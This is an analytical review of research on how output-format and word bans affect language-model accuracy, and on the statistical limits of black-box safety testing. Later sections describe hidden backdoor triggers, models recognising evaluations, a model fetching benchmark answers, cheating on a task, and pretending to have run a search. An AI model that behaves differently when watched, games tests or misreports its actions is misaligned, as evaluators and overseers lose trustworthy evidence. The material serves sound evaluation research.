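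The test set had 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, 500 competition mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles. Each model answered each question once with each prompt, with extended reasoning turned off and a limit of 8,192 tokens. A correct answer counted even if the model got the format wrong. The researchers first checked the mathematics answers with a fixed program, but it missed many correct answers written in unfamiliar markup. When they switched to a judge model, the average tax in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

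The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four formats. In the last column, software also enforced the format by blocking any token that would break it.

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | All three | All three, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, average | −3.2 | −6.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −5.8 |
| gpt-5-nano | −2.8 | −1.7 | −11.0 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
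| gpt-5.4-nano | −1.4 | −1.5 | +10.4 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| grok-4.1-fast | −0.9 | +3.2 | +5.3 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The losses of open-weight and closed-weight models overlap. Without enforcement, the open-weight models lost between 0.9 points (Olmo-3.1-32B) and 6.6 points (Qwen3-8B), and the closed-weight gpt-5-nano lost 5.2, towards the worse end of that range. Lee and colleagues describe gpt-5-nano as an older model and conclude that the newer closed-weight models have overcome the problem.

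For OpenAI's models, that conclusion depends heavily on the logic puzzles. The older nano model lost 11.0 points on them and the newer one gained 10.4, but both lost a little on science and mathematics, about 2.2 points and 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that gpt-5.4-nano and grok-4.1-fast had solved only when a format was required. Most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors, and the researchers suggest that a template with a space for reasoning helped the models work through the clues. If so, the gain is real, but it arises because the models reasoned less well in free text than they could have. An average of +2.5 can include both a gain from the template and a small loss from the format.

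When the service enforced the output format, gpt-5.4-nano lost 15.9 points on average. It did well with enforced JSON, but in mathematics it lost 59.4 points with enforced XML and 28.7 with LaTeX. Its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working out a solution. On one XML prompt it scored 29.5%, while the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats. The fault could also be in the software that enforces the format. Outsiders can't inspect the training or the software. Either way, a model that copes well when a prompt requests a format can still fail badly when the service enforces it.

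### Why the two results differ

#### The kind of constraint

A JSON field can hold any prose, but a comma ban affects almost every sentence. Companies also have good reason to train their models on JSON, because customers' programs depend on it, and little reason to train them to write without commas. If the newer models' resistance comes from training on JSON, there is no reason to expect it to help with commas. The gap between JSON and XML in gpt-5.4-nano's enforced results fits this explanation.

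But GPT-4o-mini also does badly with some formats. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave it 100 competition mathematics problems at the hardest level of a standard set. It solved 62.3% when told only to think step by step, but 34.3% when it had to fill in a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of each step. In a separate run, it solved 58.3% with a template that had a single field for reasoning, compared with 59.0% in free text. So the difference between bans and formats can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can fail with either. How demanding the format is seems to matter at least as much.

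#### Comprehensiveness and accuracy

The two studies also measured different things, comprehensiveness in one and accuracy in the other. A shorter answer will usually be less comprehensive, but it can still be correct. The figures are also on different scales, since 31.0% is a fall in a judge's score and 5.2 points is a share of questions. Both studies tested a version of OLMo-3-7B, which lost 37.7% of its comprehensiveness under the bans and 3.5 points of accuracy with the formats.

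The formats also often shortened answers. Among the open-weight models, 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and the median change was a cut of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed greatly in either direction. A shorter answer therefore reduces accuracy mainly when it leaves out working the model needed. One of the newer closed-weight models could write half as much when commas were banned and still do well on Lee and colleagues' questions.

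GPT-4o-mini is the best model for examining this difference because researchers have tested it in several ways. The table includes Jehu-Appiah's ban on filler words.

| Constraint on GPT-4o-mini | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight word and punctuation bans | Open-ended questions, comprehensiveness out of 10 | 8.97 | 6.19 |
| Ban on 20 filler words | Reasoning questions, % correct | 84.0 | 82.7 |
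| JSON with one reasoning field | Hard mathematics, % correct | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| Long JSON template | Hard mathematics, % correct | 62.3 | 34.3 |

The first two rows are not a clean comparison, because avoiding "very" and "just" is much easier than avoiding commas. They are still consistent with the idea that a ban can remove a lot of content and leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Lee and colleagues also tested open-ended writing, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. When gpt-5-nano had to write in LaTeX, its score fell by 4.8 points from 61.7, or by 4.0 points when the judge saw the text without the markup. With reasoning turned on, the loss rose to 7.9 points. The researchers report the newer closed-weight models' resistance only for questions with right answers, so those models may well also write worse under constraints.

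#### The generation of the model

The three closed-weight models that resisted the format tax are newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, so perhaps a newer model would also cope with a comma ban. Among the open-weight models, however, the newer Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B (2025) lost more under the bans than Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (2024). These models come from different developers, so the comparison provides little evidence about progress within one company. The two nano models are a better comparison, but only for formats.

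#### The number of models

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found this weakness in the one closed-weight model they tested, which doesn't show that most closed-weight models have it. Lee and colleagues tested four, from three companies, and say that is too few for a general conclusion. Across both studies, two of the five closed-weight models, both from OpenAI, had clear losses without enforcement.

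All five models are also small or cheap versions, judging by "mini", "nano", "haiku" and "fast" in their names. Neither study tested a flagship model. People who choose a commercial model for its quality will often use one considerably stronger than these.

Closing the weights is unlikely to make a model robust by itself, since a model does the same calculations whether or not anyone can download it. Any difference in robustness between closed and open models would have to come from something that tends to go with being closed, such as size, the amount of training, or complaints from paying customers about broken JSON.

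### Does spare capacity explain the difference?

Fan argues that the important variable is how much spare capacity a model has after doing the task. On this view, a strong model can reason and fill in a template at the same time, while a model near its limit reasons less when it also has to fill in the template. Fan tested only closed-weight models, so the differences between them can't be due to whether their weights are open or closed.

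Fan compared the long JSON template with a "detailed prose" prompt, which asked for the same analysis in ordinary text. The comparison separates the effect of the format from that of longer instructions. The table gives the percentage of hard mathematics problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
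| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Almost a third of GPT-4o-mini's loss appeared with the detailed prose prompt, and the rest came with the JSON. In a separate run, letting the model reason freely before putting the result into JSON raised its score from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it achieved in free text. Lee and colleagues also found that their open-weight models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they answered first and formatted afterwards. Both results resemble the success of rewriting under the word bans, and they make it more plausible that GPT-4o-mini could write a full answer without commas if it first drafted one without that restriction.

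#### One model, three results

Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points in Fan's test but gained 1.2 in Lee and colleagues', mostly because the test settings differed. Fan limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers were cut off. With a limit of 8,192, the same as Lee and colleagues used, only 2% were cut off, and the loss shrank to 4.7 points. Fan's problems were also harder and the template much longer. With a single reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than in free text.

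So a tester could report that Haiku 4.5 is very fragile, slightly fragile or perfectly robust, depending on the length limit and the template. The differences between these results are much larger than the average gap between open and closed models in Lee and colleagues' study.

#### How good is the evidence for capacity?

Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate in free text but differed by more than 30 points with the JSON template, so free-text accuracy, the obvious measure of capacity, doesn't explain the gap. Fan suggests that efficiency does. On the problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which left Haiku less room for the template. That explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but this is a simpler problem than a shortage of capacity. GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence of such a shortage, because none of its answers reached the token limit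 and raising the limit barely helped.

Fan also compared each model's loss on each test with its capacity, measured as its average score on the other hard tests. Across 16 combinations of model and test, models with more capacity tended to lose less, with a correlation of 0.50 (p = 0.047). This supports the idea, but 16 data points from four models are limited evidence.

Fan tested a flagship model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the effect on 133 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its score fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only with JSON, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.092). On 198 science questions, its score fell by 4.0 points, which was also not significant. Combining the two sets gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the results, and adding a third set raises p to 0.17.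 Opus 4.7 may have a small format tax, but these results aren't good evidence that it does.

The result for Sonnet is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-template test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Its scores in free text and with simpler templates stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. Even if that explanation is right, people using Sonnet with a long template at the time of the repeat would have got worse results, and therefore faced a larger format tax.

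Limited capacity also explains the effects of the word bans poorly. GPT-4o-mini's collapse is what one might expect from a model with little spare capacity, but Llama-3.3-70B lost more comprehensiveness than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Explaining photosynthesis should not take either Llama model close to its limit. Fan tested only questions with right answers and says the effect may differ on open-ended tasks.

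#### Studies of format and wording that complicate the picture

Some apparent effects of output format may have other causes. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Ordinary comparisons of scores suggested that structured output helped in some cases, hurt in others and made no difference in the rest. When the researchers used a causal analysis to try to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions, they found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

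This is a reason not to read a cause into every difference in scores. However, failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and the analysis relies on an assumption about how instructions, format and answers are related. Fan's results for GPT-4o suggest that the task matters too: the long template made little difference on school mathematics but lowered the model's score by 12.2 points on the hard problems. Yuan and colleagues also found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All three are closed-weight, so some other property of the model seems to matter here too.

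*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-Plus, a model that Alibaba runs as a service, on 12,000 instructions with ten altered versions of each. The alterations included typing errors and irrelevant background information. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores across versions (R² = 0.70). This is weaker support for the capacity explanation than it may seem, because part of the correlation is automatic. One very bad answer both lowers the average and increases the spread. The study also compares instructions within one model, so it can't show whether stronger models are more consistent than weaker ones.

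### Do larger closed models cope with different wording?

Two studies tested flagship models by changing the wording of prompts rather than by imposing bans. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models on IFEval++, which extends a standard test called IFEval. The original has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". For each prompt, the researchers added nine similar versions: three rephrasings, three with an extra requirement, and three with a slightly different requirement or task.

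Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups of ten prompts in which a model passes all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but had a reliable@10 of 78.4%, a relative fall of 18.3%, the smallest of any model tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, fell by 54.7%, and the tiny open-weight Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8%.

These falls are less serious than they sound. Much of GPT-5's drop from 95.9% to 78.4% comes from requiring ten passes instead of one, and would appear even if the changes in wording had no effect. If a model had a 95.9% chance of passing any prompt, whatever its wording, and each pass were independent of the others, its chance of passing ten in a row would be 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures tended to occur in the same groups. Comparing the result with ten attempts at the same prompt would show how much the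 wording itself matters.

Closed models did somewhat better as a group, with a median relative fall of about 30%, compared with about 35% for open models. But the ranges overlap almost completely. Only two of the 20 closed models fell by less than the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which fell by 22.9%. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, and Llama did so in 88.9%. The difference was larger when the prompts had an extra requirement, with GPT-5 at 86.5% and Llama at 80.0%.

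IFEval++ also can't detect response collapse, because it scores only whether the model obeyed the requirement. Qwen's 55-word explanation of vaccines would pass a test that bans the word "the". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure content quality, so a model could score high with short, unhelpful answers.

The second study found almost no sensitivity to wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the entrance test for American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third asked for only the letter of the correct answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on the three prompts. The scores of the other closed models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also stayed within a percentage point, and none of the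 eight models showed a significant difference between prompts.

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small, so Ku also checked whether the differences were reliably smaller than two percentage points, comparing each pair of prompts on the whole test and on each of its two sections. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed eight, as did DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, which again suggests that open weights are not the problem. Two small open-weight models passed none because their answers varied too much to rule out a difference of two points, although their averages hardly changed.

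This is good evidence that the wording of a prompt need not affect a flagship model's accuracy. But the questions were easy for these models, and a distraction is less likely to cause errors on easy questions. The questions were also old enough that the models may have seen them in training. Ku's other set, published after the models' training data ended, had only 77 questions, too few to rule out small effects.

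The letter-only prompt is the closest here to a lexical constraint, because it removes the whole visible explanation. The models stayed accurate, presumably because they had already reasoned in text the instruction did not restrict. In a separate experiment, turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Ku did not test the letter-only prompt with reasoning turned off, which would have been a harder test.

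No published study appears to have tested how word or punctuation bans affect the completeness of answers from a closed-weight model released in 2026. The July 2026 Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues used open-weight models. It is therefore unknown whether Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would write a much shorter answer if told not to use commas.

### Safety is a separate question

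Closed models can score much better than open ones on a safety test without being more robust in the sense used here. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." A judge model assessed whether each response violated medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones.

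That large gap is in how often models do something harmful, not in how much their behaviour changes when the wording does. Training a model to refuse requests to ignore an alarm also doesn't train it to explain vaccines without commas. Open weights may not even be the cause of the safety gap, because larger and newer open-weight models tended to be safer. The result is relevant to choosing a model for a hospital, but it can't settle the disagreement about constraints.

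### What would a sound comparison need?

To test whether closed models share the weakness, researchers would have to give open and closed models the same questions and constraints, then compare how much each model's scores drop. Comparing only the constrained scores would mostly show which model was better to begin with. The most informative design would test both word bans and required formats, each on both open-ended questions and questions with right answers. If the newer closed models stayed accurate under a comma ban but gave less comprehensive answers, the two April papers' use of different measures would explain much of the conflict between them.

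Researchers also need to match the models carefully. If they compared GPT-6.2 Astra with an open model of 7 billion weights, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from openness or from size, age or cost. Some companies, such as OpenAI (with gpt-oss) and Google (with Gemma), release open models as well as closed ones, so researchers could compare open and closed models of similar age from the same developer. They should include at least one flagship and one cheap model from each company.

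Several settings should be the same for every model and for both versions of each question:

- The prompt should state the desired length.
- The token limit should be high enough for the reasoning and the answer together. Haiku's results show how much a low limit can distort the comparison.
- Reasoning should be off for all models or on for all models, ideally with a run of each. A model that reasons can draft an answer with commas and then remove them, which is the rewriting test in a single request. Where a model can't turn reasoning off, it belongs only in the second comparison.
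- The same judges should score every pair side by side, and at least one judge should come from a company with no model in the test.

Each question also needs a third version with a harmless ban, such as one on the word "zebra", as a control. The researchers should send the versions of each question close together and in random order. Then, if the provider changes something during the experiment, as may have happened with Sonnet, the change will affect all versions about equally.

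## How much can a limited number of queries rule out?

Some weaknesses are so common that a small test will find them. GPT-4o-mini's answers got worse under the word and punctuation bans in almost every comparison, so even a dozen comparisons would have pointed to a problem. Rare failures are harder to find. If a model returns a useless fragment for one in 1,000 requests that ban commas, a tester who sends 300 such requests has only a 26% chance of seeing one.

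### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

If a model gives 3,000 answers without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be close to 0.1%. At that rate, a service would fail on about 10,000 of every ten million similar requests. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 answers without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 answers raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

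The rule assumes independent requests, and repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. A tester could collect 3,000 answers by asking 40 questions 75 times each. If failures depend mainly on the question, the sample size is effectively 40, and the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If a judge model detects only half of the failures, 3,000 answers with no detected failures give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Missed failures are a real risk when the judge scores answers one at a time.

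The most important limit is that the bound covers only requests like the ones tested. Clean answers to 3,000 English science questions are no evidence about legal questions in Turkish. Researchers who write their own questions don't have a random sample of what customers send, so strictly speaking their bound doesn't apply to customers' requests.

### When real use differs from the test

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how far this mismatch can mislead a tester. The paper considers a model that behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Three numbers describe the situation:

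- ε is the probability that an input in the test is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger, and it is larger than ε.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs, where a loss of 0 is a perfect result and 1 is a complete failure.

Triggers can be ordinary. In one of Srivastava's examples, a carmaker tests a self-driving car mostly on clear roads and sells it to someone who lives where it snows. For a language model, the trigger could be an instruction such as "no preamble". A developer who puts it in a system prompt sends it with every request, so δ is 1 for that developer, but a public test may never include it.

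The proof compares two models that give identical answers to everything except triggers. One is safe, and the other fails on triggers. A tester draws m inputs at random from the test set. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of them is a trigger, and the tester sees exactly what the safe model would have produced. But in real use the two models' average losses differ by at least δL, so whatever the tester concludes from those answers must be wrong about one of them. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the tester's average error is no smaller than

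(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, then one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, a fifth of real requests are triggers, and the model fails completely on each trigger. With m = 1,000 queries, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and δL/4 is 0.05, so the error is at least about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. This bound is cautious. If the safe model never fails, the best strategy after a clean test is to guess a failure rate of about 9.5%, roughly halfway between the two models' rates, which gives an average error of about 9.5 points for either model.

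The 3/n rule gives the same tester an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound is correct for the test inputs, but the failure rate in real use could still be 20%.

More queries help, but slowly. The tester needs ln(20)/ε queries, or about 30,000 in this example, for a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger. Even then, the tester learns only that triggers exist, not how common they are in real use. Averaging the test results doesn't solve this, because the average settles at the failure rate in the test, 0.01% here, however many queries the tester sends. Srivastava's remark that the average becomes accurate after roughly 1/ε queries therefore can't be right in general. To estimate the 20% failure rate in real use, the tester needs information about that use.

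### Testers who choose their queries

The bound above applies only to testers who draw inputs at random from a fixed source, and most people don't look for weaknesses that way. A tester who suspects that system prompts cause failures can include one in every query instead of waiting for them to appear at random.

Srivastava has a separate theorem for testers who choose each query in light of the previous answers. It scatters the triggers over all possible inputs as if at random, so that every query has the same probability ε of hitting one and no strategy improves the odds. The minimum error is then

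(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller than before, because triggers scattered at random are as rare in real use as in the test. On average, the unsafe model now fails on one real request in 10,000, so a tester who wrongly calls it perfectly safe is off by only 0.01 percentage points. That error could still matter to a service with many millions of users, but the result is much weaker than the first.

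Srivastava uses cryptography to create a large gap between testing and use against such a tester. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. In the proof, every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. Anyone with the key can add a matching second part to any request. If all real requests include one, the model misbehaves every time in use, while a tester who has neither the key nor the function has almost no chance of finding a match.

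The existence of such functions is a standard but unproven assumption, though a secret password too long to guess would do the same job without them. The more important assumption is that real requests contain something the tester never sees. Testers of a commercial model use the same endpoint as customers, so the provider would have to build the check into the model and then mark customers' requests but not testers'. A tester who obtained one marked request could send it again and see the misbehaviour.

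These theorems are about the worst model anyone could build. Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. They show that good black-box results can't guarantee safety in every possible case, not that such results are usually misleading.

#### Samples or weights?

Srivastava presents access to the weights as a way around these limits. The method uses a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether an input is a trigger. The theorem gives a sample size sufficient to estimate the average loss in real use to within a chosen margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that size is about 39,500 inputs from the test and as many from real use, even with a perfect probe.

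The tester in this theorem has inputs from real use, which the black-box testers in the earlier theorems lacked. A black-box tester with such inputs could send them to the model, score the answers and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average that Srivastava also uses, about 740 inputs would be enough for the same margin and confidence. So the advantage in this theorem comes from the samples of real use, not from the weights.

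The comparison also makes the probe look better than it is, because the proof treats the average loss on triggers as if it came from the full set of test inputs. With ε = 0.0001, only about four of the 39,500 inputs would be triggers. Weights can still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out why a model fails, but a random sample of real user inputs is better for estimating how often it fails.

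### Do models behave differently when tested?

One possible trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. A model that had this ability and behaved differently in each setting would be close to Srivastava's unsafe model, even if nobody had planned it.

Current models can distinguish tests from real conversations to some extent. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed-weight family did best, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest overall, and the four open-weight models scored about 0.8.

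Real conversations are hard to collect, and the choice of conversations affects the results. Li and colleagues found that every judge model they tried, whichever company had made it, rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. They also drew their collection from public sources, which may differ from any one provider's traffic.

OpenAI has access to its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own ChatGPT conversations and test transcripts. They also searched its reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and for any discussion of how someone was overseeing or grading it. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in each case.

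| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

The model's classifications depended largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The last two rows show that a model can recognise a test when asked, yet not mention it while working on the task. A tester who searches the visible text for remarks about testing will therefore miss most cases where the model recognises a test, and outside testers usually can't see the full reasoning.

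Srivastava's formula can be applied to these figures. Suppose a model behaved worse whenever it classified a request as real, and that it classified requests as GPT-5.2 did. Then δ would be about 0.95. In the tests for scheming, where only 0.01% of transcripts were classified as real, ε would be 0.0001, and a tester would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the worse behaviour at least once. A gap as wide as the one in the worked example can therefore arise without any secret code, though these figures don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way.

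#### From recognition to behaviour

It is less clear whether models act on this recognition, and the answer seems to vary by model and by test. Developers and evaluators take the possibility seriously. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of safety tests from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report it published with the model). In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another leading model for the same reason.

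Anthropic has since reported stronger signs of an effect. Its researchers read a model's internal state during simulated audits, and a judge model then decides whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that it did in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because testers need to know the direction of an error to correct for it.

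A model that recognizes a test of ability can also score differently on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search test it was taking and obtained the answers instead of searching for them as intended. Such a score overstates how well the model can search.

Other evidence suggests the effects are small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they were supposedly being observed. It also cites research that found little effect on behaviour when a model stated that it was being tested.

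The most direct comparison with real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed scores a lot, with correct and incorrect purposes moving them in opposite directions. The models may therefore have guessed wrongly what the tester wanted, which made them look less safe in the tests than they were.

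A small experiment on a current flagship model fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. It isn't clear whether Fable 5.2 responded to being told that the task was part of a benchmark or to being told what the benchmark measures. peralice did the work in a couple of days, mainly in one environment, and calls it very tentative. Still, one sentence that left the task the same sharply changed the behaviour of a closed-weight flagship.

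Nearly all of this evidence concerns safety, honesty or cheating, and none of these studies measured whether a model writes fuller explanations when its output appears to be graded. If it does, a robustness test could underestimate the effect of a comma ban on ordinary users. The test might instead overestimate the effect if the model treated the ban as the main thing being tested and followed it at the expense of everything else. Li and colleagues recommend that testers report how recognisable their test is alongside the results, which would help readers judge how much this might have distorted them.

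### Testing on requests like the real ones

The best way to address both the mismatch and the recognition problem is to test on messages people really send. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply. A judge model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers ran the same count on real traffic after the model's release. They didn't need to disguise the tests, because GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of its simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as it did for real ones.

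The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Among 13 cases in which a rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7, about as many as guessing would. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. In one particularly large error, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which can distort an estimate even when the requests are right.

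Outsiders can't obtain private conversations, but they can test models on public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the text. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. By the same 3/n rule, if the true failure rate is 0.003%, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

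For 95% of the comparisons, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell whether a failure affects 0.1% of replies or 0.5%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge, as an outside tester would have to, increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For the six kinds of failure most connected with tools and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little of this work because people hardly used chatbots for it in 2023.

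According to Srivastava, using a substitute for real requests adds at most τL to the error if no set of requests differs in probability by more than τ between the two. An outsider can't measure τ without the private data. OpenAI could check WildChat only against its own models. Because WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, the collection may represent other companies' customers less well.

#### More requests and fewer repeats

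WildChat would still be better than 40 hand-written questions for testing robustness. A researcher could draw 3,000 different conversations at random and send the final request from each one twice, once unchanged and once with an added instruction not to use commas. The 3/n rule would then apply to chat requests of that kind, and the requests would probably look less like an exam. This design is best for finding rare failures, but repeating each request is better for checking whether a particular poor answer was bad luck.

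Testers should also deliberately sample suspected weak points. If they send 300 requests under each of ten common system prompts and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for each prompt. Anyone who knows how often each prompt is used in practice can weight the ten results to estimate the overall rate. This method covers every trigger the tester thinks of, but only a random sample of real use will help with the others.

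#### Checking after release

A company that builds on a commercial model can draw an ideal sample from its own requests, because they are its real use. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a day and checks a random 1% of the answers. If it finds no failures in the 3,000 answers it checks over 30 days, the upper bound on its own service's failure rate is 0.1%. The company doesn't need to guess what triggers failures, and nothing in the sampled requests indicates that their answers will be checked.

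The calculation assumes the failure rate stays the same all month. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and the next. Some of the variation may come from changes in what users asked, but OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in service.

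## What changes behind an unchanged model name?

A company that checks a sample of a model's answers for a month learns little about the next month's answers if the model changes in between. The provider can alter the serving configuration without changing the model's name. In late April 2025, GPT-4o in ChatGPT went through three configurations within five days, all under the same name.

### What a stable reference would be

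Ristea and Mavroudis call a model name a stable reference if everyone who uses it in a given context gets the same configuration. A context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. For example, a name could be stable for one customer during one afternoon but not for all customers over a year. The reference fails when the same name leads to materially different configurations.

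Software files can have a much stricter kind of name called a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. If a security researcher finds a flaw in a file and publishes the file's hash, anyone can check years later whether they have the same file, without having to trust the company that wrote it.

Users of a commercial model can't compute anything comparable, because they never have the configuration. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, has closer equivalents. A Git branch is a name that moves to the newest version, like an alias. A Git tag is supposed to stay on one version, but people can move it. A model snapshot is like a tag, because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its word.

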